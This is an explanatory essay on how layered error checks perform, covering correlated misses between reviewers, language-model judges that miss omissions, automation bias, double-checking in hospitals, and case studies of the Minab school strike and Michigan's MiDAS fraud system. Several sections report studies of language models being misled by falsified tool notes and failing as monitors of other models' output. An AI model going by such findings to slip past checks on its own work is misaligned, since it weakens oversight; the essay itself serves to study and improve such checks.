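The errors discussed so far arise by accident and are spread across the routes in fixed proportions. But a person who wants a wrong approval may be able to choose the route with the weakest check.

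If an office with the two routes described above receives 1,000 dishonest applications and assigns them at random, about 45 of the 900 under full review succeed, along with 90 of the 100 on the fast route, or 135 in total. If the applicants know what gets a claim onto the fast route and can arrange it, 900 succeed. Improving the full review would then make no difference, because none of these applicants goes through it.

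When applicants can freely choose their route, their success rate depends only on the lowest catch rate among the routes open to them. This case comes closest to the proverb about the weakest link, whereas with accidental errors each route's catch rate counts in proportion to its traffic.

Hirshleifer's paper also covers a weakest-link case, in which the community gets only the minimum of what its members provide. In the standard illustration, each resident of a circular island builds a stretch of dyke, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply this kind of public good less severely than an ordinary one, since nobody can rely on someone else to make up for a low stretch.

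Varian's model predicts that reliability in the weakest-link case depends on the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, because nobody gains by making more effort than that person does. If the members' costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone whose cost is very high, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows. But when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, a larger group makes the system more reliable.

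An office can deter people with an imperfect check. Varian also considers an attacker and a defender who can each put effort into the same system. If effort is a smaller burden for the defender, relative to what he has at stake, than for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. But the model has only one point of attack, and an office with several routes has to deter attackers on each of them.

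### When the correction is wrong

All of these formulas assume that an error disappears once someone has caught it. In practice the reviewer may replace one wrong answer with another, or "correct" something that was right. Dastidar includes both possibilities in a model of software that checks its own work. Written in terms of errors, the result is

new error rate = *e* × (1 − *c* × *r*) + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*

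Here *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, as before. The fix rate *r* is the share of caught errors that the correction puts right, and the breakage rate *b* is the share of false alarms that end up spoiling a correct result. The check reduces errors only if

*e* × *c* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *b*

In the first benefits-office example, a caseworker whose objections were final, so that *r* and *b* were both 1, cut the error rate from 5% to 2.9%. If the software improves until only 1% of its flags are wrong, the caseworker, with the same 80% catch rate and 2% false-alarm rate, raises the error rate from 1% to 2.2%. She does more harm than good once the software's error rate drops below about 2.4%.

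Dastidar measured most of these quantities in Leni, an AI business analyst sold by his company. Leni edited spreadsheets for 400 test tasks in April 2026. On 397 of them, the system recalculated the finished spreadsheet with separate software, and a small language model compared the result with the instructions. Forty of the 397 spreadsheets were wrong. The checker flagged eight of these and none of the 357 correct ones. The system repaired six of the eight.

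The catch rate was therefore 20% and the fix rate 75%, so the check removed 15% of the errors. Accuracy over all 400 tasks rose from 89.75% to 91.25%. Even this weak check did no visible harm, because it caused no observed false alarms. The paper estimates that better detection could add up to eight percentage points, but only if the system also repaired every newly caught error. At the observed fix rate, the gain would be six points.

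The company was testing its own product, and the fix rate is based on eight cases. The model also predicts that such checks become more valuable in longer tasks. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, removing 15% of the errors at every step raises overall success from about 60% to 65%. Dastidar notes that the company's data do not yet test this prediction.

Other systems have had much lower fix rates. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied language models that answered maths and science questions, then revised their answers after reading other models' answers or reviewing their own. The study counted any change of answer as a detection. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. Telling such a model to look harder for mistakes may produce more changes but not many more right answers.

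The paper also states that fewer than 2% of the changes were made to correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy figures. In one self-review test, GPT-4.1 changed about 22% of its answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. If the 2% figure held, accuracy should have risen by roughly seven points, but it fell by two. Unless unreadable answers explain the gap, the model must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones. The 2% figure therefore needs confirmation. The models tested were also well behind the best available in 2026, and the questions had a single right answer, unlike most office decisions.

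Unlike these models, a human reviewer can report that something looks wrong without supplying the right answer. The office can then hold the letter until someone finds the answer, which delays the letter but keeps the error from reaching the claimant.

### Checking early or at the end

An error may also become harder to see as people or programs build on it. If the doubled wages are used to calculate an annual income, and that income is used to explain why the claimant no longer qualifies, the proofreader sees a well-argued paragraph but not the doubled wages.

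Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this with a chain of four language-model programs that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned the results into prose, and the fourth reviewed the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures across 140 reports after the extraction stage. A separate language model with no access to the sources flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the extracted figures, but only 50.9% in the final text. An automatic comparison with reference values found 91.9% in the extracted figures and 67.1% in the final text.

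They then compared three ways of checking the reports:

| | No checks | Check at the end | Check after each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |

About 39% of the errors disappeared without any check when later programs dropped or changed the figures. The check at the end had almost no effect. Singh and Pawar attribute this to timing, but their end check could only flag errors, and no later program corrected them. The checks between stages passed corrected figures on. Since the automatic comparison still found two thirds of the errors in the final text, an end check that could send reports back might have removed many of them. The fall in detection from the first stage to the last is better evidence that early checking is easier.

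Together, the checks between stages flagged 76.9% of the planted errors, but only 54.0% were fully corrected. In about a third of the interventions, the check removed the incorrect figure but the next program failed to replace it with the correct one. The checks also had reference values to compare against, which a benefits office would have to get from the employer or the bank.

The experiment also shows that multiplying miss rates can underestimate how many errors get through. The three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, and 23.1% of the errors passed all three. If the checks had missed errors independently, only 10.6% (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) would have. The difference arose because the later checks mostly flagged errors that the first had already found.

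The 10.7% for the last check is also too low. It appears to be a share of all 346 planted errors, but only about a quarter of them were still in the text by then. As a share of the remaining errors, it could be as high as 43%. The early check still accounted for nearly all the errors flagged, since the other two together added only 1.5 percentage points to the share flagged.

Kremer's theory seems to imply the opposite. In a version of his model where workers perform tasks in sequence and notice defects between stages, the most skilled people work at the last stages, because a mistake there spoils work that is closer to completion. He gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands.

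Singh and Pawar's result is about where to look for errors, and Kremer's is about where to assign the people who make the fewest. A benefits office could reasonably apply both by checking the wages before the model uses them and giving the letters to its most careful employee, since only the claimant will read them after her.

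## Why a second check often adds less than expected

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. Usually, though, an error that gets past the first reviewer is more likely than other errors to get past the second, so the pair misses more than 1%.

For two checks with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂,

joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + covariance

The covariance is zero if the two checks miss errors independently and positive if they tend to miss the same ones. It equals the correlation between the misses multiplied by √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so with a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, of errors.

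| Correlation between misses | Both checks miss | Second check's catch rate on errors the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A less accurate second check can catch more of the errors the first check misses if its own misses are less correlated with the first's. Suppose the first check misses 10% of errors. A second check that misses half of all errors, independently of the first, leaves 5% undetected. One that misses only 10%, but with a correlation of 0.5 between its misses and the first's, leaves 5.5%.

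Two reviewers can miss the same errors without influencing each other, because the same cases are hard for both. Suppose 90% of errors are easy to catch and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 82% of them. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all errors. Even if they never communicate, 6.8% of all errors get past both.

Automation bias makes the two checks more dependent, because the reviewer's judgement moves toward the output under review. Lyell and colleagues found that medical students missed 49.1% of dangerous prescriptions when they had no alerts, but 77.8% of those that faulty software had failed to flag. If such software missed one dangerous prescription in ten and the students' misses were independent of the software's, both would miss 4.9% of dangerous prescriptions. At the 77.8% rate, both would miss 7.8%.

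### Both checks read the same material

Adding reviewers will not catch an error that leaves no trace in the file they share, such as wages that an employer reported twice. A second reviewer who reads only the first reviewer's summary sees even less, because she also misses any fact the summary omits. A photo line-up built around a software match has a related weakness, because the software has already influenced whose face the witness sees.

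The reference a check relies on may itself be wrong. AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes, and developers often test them by comparing a draft with a note written by a clinician. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 such reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out much of a conversation. Still, a check against such a note would miss any mistake the draft shared with it.

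### Language models that make the same mistakes

One language model can check another's work cheaply and without fatigue, but models often fail on the same questions and in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of test results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both failed, or about 22% of all questions, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Models with shared characteristics agreed more often when wrong, as did more accurate models.

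Comparing two models' answers exposes an error when the answers differ, but not when both models give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 4%. If each picks at random among three wrong options, their answers match in a third of those cases, and the comparison misses errors on 1.3% of all questions. If their answers match in 87% of those cases, it misses errors on 3.5%.

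In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. A vote that gave more weight to the stronger models might have done better.

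A company choosing a model to review another model's work faces a trade-off. A more accurate reviewer makes fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be the same mistakes the first model makes. The company can find out which reviewer is better only by testing candidates on errors the first model has made.

Letting models discuss their answers has had mixed results. Nilayam and colleagues ran debates in which three copies of a model read one another's answers over five rounds. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% for GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics, but fell from 42% to 33% for a small Llama model on school mathematics. Models of similar ability also differed greatly in how often they changed their answers. On one set of hard problems, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash began with 76% and 79% accuracy, but GPT-4.1 changed 9.2% of its answers during the debate and Gemini only 1.3%.

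### AI judges and missing facts

Fox and colleagues audited the reference notes to test AI judges, language models that read a transcript and a note and flag problems. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. In 298 pairs they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct version, where guessing would give 50%.

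Eight judge designs scored 79% to 94% on added or altered content and 50% to 63% on omissions. When judges saw one note at a time, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones. This is probably because a judge can look up an added statement in the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no text to look up. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes did not produce usable detection, as one would expect if every vote misses the same omissions.

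Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in three published audits of AI-drafted notes. Suppose 60 of 100 errors are omissions and the other 40 are added or altered content. A judge that catches 80% of those 40 but none of the omissions leaves 68 errors. A second judge of the same kind would remove only about six more, even if it independently caught 80% of the eight remaining errors in added or altered content.

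Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%, and another detected 24.6% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Both failed when the note repeated the missing fact somewhere else.

Physicians do not seem to have this blind spot. In a separate experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other planted errors. A physician could therefore catch more of the errors an AI judge misses than a second AI judge would, even if the physician's overall catch rate were lower.

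### Following a tool's all-clear

A second reviewer can see all the evidence and still follow the first check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models whether pieces of C and C++ code contained security flaws. They also gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. They falsified some of the notes, either to report a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or to report that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). A model could refute either by reading the code.

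The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flaws when given false assurances, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. In a replication with seven other models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. Two configurations in the original experiment showed no loss, possibly because they called most code vulnerable regardless of the notes.

False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after a true note, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the safety check and find it. So the models tended to test alarms against the code but accept assurances. A second check needs the opposite tendency, because it is mainly useful for catching cases that the first check wrongly cleared.

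Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. When one model verified each note in a separate step and then saw which notes had failed, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, and that gain could have been due to chance.

### When people know that someone else checks

People may put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 10% of errors, but two reviewers who rely on each other relax until each misses 30%. Even if their misses are independent, the pair misses 9%. If their misses have a correlation of only 0.1, the pair misses 11.1%, more than the single reviewer.

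In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Dietlind Cymek had people monitor an automated system alone or in teams. Team members who expected no individual feedback cross-checked the system less and found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone. Even combined, their results were no better than one person's. When team members expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as well as people working alone, and the teams did better.

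Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (*Lean back or lean in?*, 2023) looked for the same effect with a robot as the partner. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Only a small square of each image was sharp, and it followed the mouse, so the software could record where the students looked and for how long. About half worked alone. The others checked boards after a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five.

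Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students with the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, took about the same time and reported putting in a lot of effort. The researchers suspect that students with the robot looked at defects without taking them in, as some participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments had.

The evidence is fairly weak. The paper's p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. Only the students with a robot partner saw marks, so the experiment also cannot separate social loafing from automation bias.

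The robot and student together still did far better than either would have alone. The robot missed 5.2% of all defects, and students working alone missed about 20%. Together they missed 1.8%, assuming that the students did not remove any correct marks. If the students working with the robot had searched as well as those working alone, the combined miss rate would have been 0.8%.

### Double-checking medicines

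Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If nothing else differed, the second nurse caught about 29% of the errors that reached her. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking.

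The same article cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most of the studies in the review had not defined independent double-checking or had not investigated whether staff followed it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites what seems to be the same review as showing that double-checking is ineffective. That goes too far, because a study cannot show what a second check would achieve if it does not record whether the second nurse actually checked.

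*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse is led toward the answer she is supposed to verify. A signature on the chart does not show which took place. Nurses are less likely to follow the procedure when they are interrupted, have a heavy workload, have no colleague available, or believe the check is unnecessary.

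Simulations suggest that staff may skip most of the double-check procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants correctly handled a median of six of the eight planted errors and hazards, but performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check, and 48% checked the dose.

Performing the check may not be enough either. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that a double-check could have stopped, but all 29 got through. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together without recognising that it was wrong. If double-checks caught 10% of such errors, they would miss 29 in a row only about 5% of the time. However, these were simulated emergencies, and nurses on a quiet ward might catch more.

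### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that an extra safeguard can make a system less safe than it was before. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It identified three dangers:

- **Common-mode error.** An added part can cause the whole system to fail. A new guard may be working for the attackers, for instance. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a force of five includes at least one traitor 4.9% of the time, and a force of 20 does so 18% of the time.
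- **Social shirking.** Each guard does less because others are there.
- **Overcompensation.** People take more risks because they feel protected. If a benefits office adds a reviewer who catches half of the remaining errors, and then switches to a cheaper model that makes twice as many, it has gained nothing.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the effect of shirking depends on how quickly effort falls as guards are added. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tried lowering effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value with each added guard. The table shows the probability that at least one guard is effective, assuming guards succeed or fail independently.

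| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, two guards are best and six are useless. If effectiveness falls by only 5% with each added guard, every addition in the table helps or does no harm. Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was realistic, and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged.

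Bunn argued that extra guards might make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away, so a larger force could make them more willing to fight. It could also allow a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. He acknowledged that Sagan had given a warning and had not recommended against hiring guards.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But the simulation relies on assumed behaviour, so it cannot show how much real guards or reviewers relax when they get a colleague.

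### Second checks that helped

Second checks have often been worthwhile in experiments with human inspectors. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search noisy images, modelled on mammograms, for a rare target letter. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Pair members searched about as long as people working alone, so there was no sign of loafing.

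If two people had each matched the solo inspectors' catch rate and their misses had been independent, together they would have found 64%. The pairs found more than that because their members individually found slightly more than the solo inspectors, though that difference could be chance. At the members' own catch rates, pairs with independent misses would have found about 73%, so the members' misses overlapped only slightly more than they would have if independent.

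In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. The marks were complete for the first three quarters of the session and then stopped. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while the first inspectors spent 8.9. Once the marks stopped, the second inspectors still found about as many targets as people working alone, and the pairs found 67% of the targets compared with 36% for solo inspectors.

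Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews suggest that loafing is more likely when second inspectors have other tasks and can see that their partner is highly reliable. Inspectors in that situation checked much less. In a document-checking experiment, people also spent less time checking and missed more errors when they followed a reliable first reviewer, but not when they followed a less reliable one. Checking less is understandable because a good partner leaves fewer errors to find, but it becomes dangerous when that partner performs badly.

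In the 2024 study's first experiment, pairs also spent almost twice as long on each image and raised an average of 3.0 false alarms during the session, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. No solo inspector received a pair's combined time, so part of the pairs' gains may have come from extra searching rather than from a second person.

Evidence from double reading of mammograms is mixed. Some studies found that a second radiologist slightly increased cancer detection, some found no difference, and one reported that the extra false alarms outweighed the gain. A Dutch study found slightly better detection, but also slightly more false alarms, when the second radiologist did not know the first one's opinion.

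### What independence requires

A second check needs evidence that originates independently of the evidence used in the first. A bank statement can show that a government database lists someone's wages at double the true amount, but a second database that copied its figures from the first would contain the same error.

A second check also needs judgement that is independent of the first. A physician may notice missing facts that an AI judge overlooks, and a reviewer who lists the important facts before reading a note may notice more of them than a reviewer who only looks for mistakes in the text. Two copies of the same model provide little independence, and two models from different companies may not provide much more.

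The second reviewer should also record her verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. Otherwise she may shift her verdict toward it, or assume that little remains to find. Hiding the first verdict does not give her new evidence, and she may still make less effort if she knows a colleague is checking the same file. In the monitoring experiment, people kept up their effort when they expected feedback on their individual performance.

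More than one reviewer will still miss hard errors, so the office has to measure how much the reviewers' misses still depend on each other. It could give both reviewers the same 200 files with known errors. If each misses 20, about two of those misses should coincide if they are independent. If 11 coincide, the correlation is 0.5, and the second reviewer catches only nine of the 20 errors the first missed.

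## Three failures traced step by step

The catch rates in earlier sections come mostly from experiments in which researchers knew which outputs were wrong. In a real failure, nobody knows this beforehand, and the organization that made the mistake usually holds the evidence. Three failures are nonetheless documented well enough to trace the error step by step: an American missile strike on a school in Iran, false fraud findings against unemployed people in Michigan, and arrests of people whom facial recognition software had wrongly matched to a crime. Only the Michigan case has error rates.

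### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

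Almost everything known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but has not released its report. Officials involved in the inquiry described it to Bloomberg but said they could share only part of what they knew. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's account. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that three other unnamed sources spoke to CNN. Any of these people may have had reasons to blame another unit, a commander or a contractor. The table combines the accounts.

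| Step | What it was meant to check | What reportedly happened | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target database | That the record matches the site | It still listed a Revolutionary Guard facility | Why nobody corrected it |
| Monitoring of known sites | Whether a site has changed | An analyst noted changes in 2019, in a system not connected to the database | Who read the note |
| Warnings about old records | That someone re-verifies old intelligence | Commanders set the warnings aside | Which commanders, and for how many targets |
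| Target preparation in Maven | How each target fits the operation's aims | Work that used to take hours took minutes | What AI contributed to choosing this site |
| Human review before the strike | That the target is legitimate | The site stayed on the list | Whether anyone compared old and new images |
| Civilian-harm review | Whether civilians are present | The team did not review the site | Whether it would have found the school |

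The missiles seem to have hit the building they were aimed at. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The mistake was therefore in identifying the building.

The evidence that the building was a school was easy to find. The land had once belonged to the military compound next door, but satellite images show that by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a barrier separated it from the compound. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose Central Command carried out the strike, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Even if the neighbouring buildings were still in military use, that would not explain why planners aimed at this one.

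#### A caught error that nobody corrected

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 had found the error, or at least evidence of it, but the note went into a tool that did not feed the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes earlier reporting, describes that database as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

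A second chance came just before the war, when the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged intelligence on many sites as years old and in need of re-verification, according to CNN's sources. A senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could be added to the target list, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian report on the CNN story. Commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", two of CNN's sources said.

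Analysts were updating records at the time, starting with mobile targets and sites that seemed most dangerous to American forces. They left other fixed sites for later, and the bombing began before they had finished. That order makes sense for protecting the attacking force, but it does little to protect civilians near an old fixed site.

If CNN's account is right, the warning worked but the response to it failed, so the fix rate was zero. The warning may also have been hard to use, because much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old and an alert about age would have appeared on many valid targets too. Commanders who saw it constantly might have stopped treating it as evidence against any particular site. That is a guess about their reasoning, and it would not excuse skipping verification when a mistake could kill a school full of children.

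#### What Maven did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning strikes. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies. Why they expected this is unclear. If they took the lack of a flag to mean that the record was sound, they made an omission error.

This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, because one describes staff waiting for a warning that never came and the other describes commanders who received warnings and ignored them. The two groups may have used different software, or a warning about an old record may have reached commanders but not the people who worked in Maven. One set of sources may also be wrong. The published report could settle this by showing which alerts appeared, on which screens and to whom.

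The cut from hours to minutes applied to preparing lists of proposed targets, including assessing how each fitted the operation's aims. The officials did not say that the slower process had included a new check of what each building was. If it had not, the faster process in Maven removed no check on the school's identity, though it could still have left later reviewers with more targets than they could examine. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

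Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found anomalies. This suggests an automated check was feasible, but it is not evidence that Palantir had agreed to provide one before the strike.

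Public evidence does not establish that an AI system chose the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also points out. Bloomberg's sources said only that the site entered Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended first-day targets. The recommendation could have come from a language model, a simple ranking or a list planners had drawn up by hand. Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven, but the company's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used it to select targets, according to Amnesty International USA.

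#### The reviewers who were missing

Central Command's civilian-harm team might have supplied other evidence, because its work includes mapping who lives and works around a target. The Pentagon had built up such teams after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of them, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said no member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such a review was routine but not mandatory.

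The remaining person could hardly have reviewed all 1,000 targets alone. At ten minutes each, that would have taken 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The full team of ten could have done it in two or three days, though nobody knows whether ten minutes would have been enough to notice the school.

Other reviewers should have looked at the target too. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people usually confirm that each target is legitimate and refer anything odd to software that compares satellite images. A reviewer who saw only the old images would have had little reason to object, because those images matched the old record. An optional procedure also tests the intelligence behind a target. It is not publicly known whether Central Command used it, but a former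 senior intelligence official told reporters that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. A letter released by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) refers to "the lists of verified targets", so it would be useful to know what checks a site had to pass to count as verified.

#### Software, data or review

Semafor's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the human analysts who built the target lists. They said the analysts missed changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or did not enter it. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for a system instructed to search, but the system the planners used received the wrong classification and apparently did not flag it.

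The article appeared in March, before the reports about ignored warnings and excessive reliance on Maven, but its main point still holds. People can leave an error in a database, and other people can then trust software to have caught it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures, even though it may not have created the faulty intelligence.

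The error began in the data, like the doubled wages in the benefits office, but there was evidence of it in satellite images, business listings and the analyst's note. If CNN's sources are right, the weakest step was the re-verification that commanders waived, because it was the last required comparison with the real site. If they are wrong and no usable warning existed, the gap between the analyst's tool and the database is the better candidate. The mistake did not originate in Maven in either case, although the officials' account suggests that people's trust in it reduced the remaining scrutiny.

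The UN mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

A fuller official account may take some time. In October 2026, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had said the inquiry was all but complete for months, but the Pentagon still called it ongoing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, so the deadline would not take effect while the inquiry remained formally open.

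### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. Until August 2015, the system could accuse a claimant, find her guilty and start collecting the money without a staff member making the decision. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case brought by people the system had accused, a federal appeals court described how this allegedly worked.

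| Step | What it was meant to check | What reportedly happened | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of records | Whether claimants had hidden earnings | A formula spread wages over weeks when people had not worked | How many false findings the formula caused |
| Questionnaire | The claimant's explanation | Many notices went to online accounts that people no longer used, and silence led to a fraud finding | How many people never saw the questions |
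| Staff decision | Whether the claimant had lied on purpose | Most findings had no staff involvement | What staff examined in the others |
| Appeal | Whether the finding was correct | Some people learned of the finding after the deadline had passed | How many wrong findings went unchallenged |

The formula took the wages an employer had reported for a quarter and divided them evenly among the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. The formula assigns her $500 in wages for each week. She truthfully reports no wages for the last seven weeks, so she appears to have hidden $3,500. If her benefit is $300 a week, the agency could demand back the $2,100 it paid her and add a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $10,500 before interest.

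In this example, the employer's report and the claimant's report are both correct. The software creates the error when it combines them. A caseworker could find the error by asking the employer for the woman's last day of work.

The agency later reviewed its findings from this period. In a first batch of 22,427 fully automated findings, it concluded in 2016 that 93% did not involve fraud. A larger review, which it completed in 2017, also covered findings in which staff had played some part:

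| | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Of the three cases, this one comes closest to a natural comparison between bypassing a review and having one. The fully automated route handled 64% of the findings and produced about 77% of the reversals. Fraud findings with staff involvement were much less likely to be wrong, but 44% of them were still false, which is a very bad result.

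The figures do not give the staff's catch rate, because they leave out the accusations that staff rejected. Suppose 85% of the accusations that reached staff were false, the same share as among the automated findings, and staff never rejected a true one. Of every 100 accusations, 15 would be true and 85 false. For 44% of the resulting findings to be wrong, staff would have to let through about 12 of the false accusations, so they would have caught about 86% of them. But if only half of the accusations were false, the same calculation gives a catch rate of 21%.

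The lower starting rate is quite possible. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random. Under the process described in the court case, claimants who did not answer the questionnaire received an automatic finding, so the cases that reached staff may have included more people who had replied. Their answers would have given staff more information, and some of them may have had different work histories from those who never replied. "Some staff involvement" also did not necessarily mean that someone investigated the accusation, since a person who handled only one part of the file could count as involved.

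A reversal means only that the fraud finding was wrong. The person may still owe some of the money, because people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. The agency was also judging its own earlier work, partly under pressure from a lawsuit, though an agency has little reason to exaggerate how often it accused innocent people.

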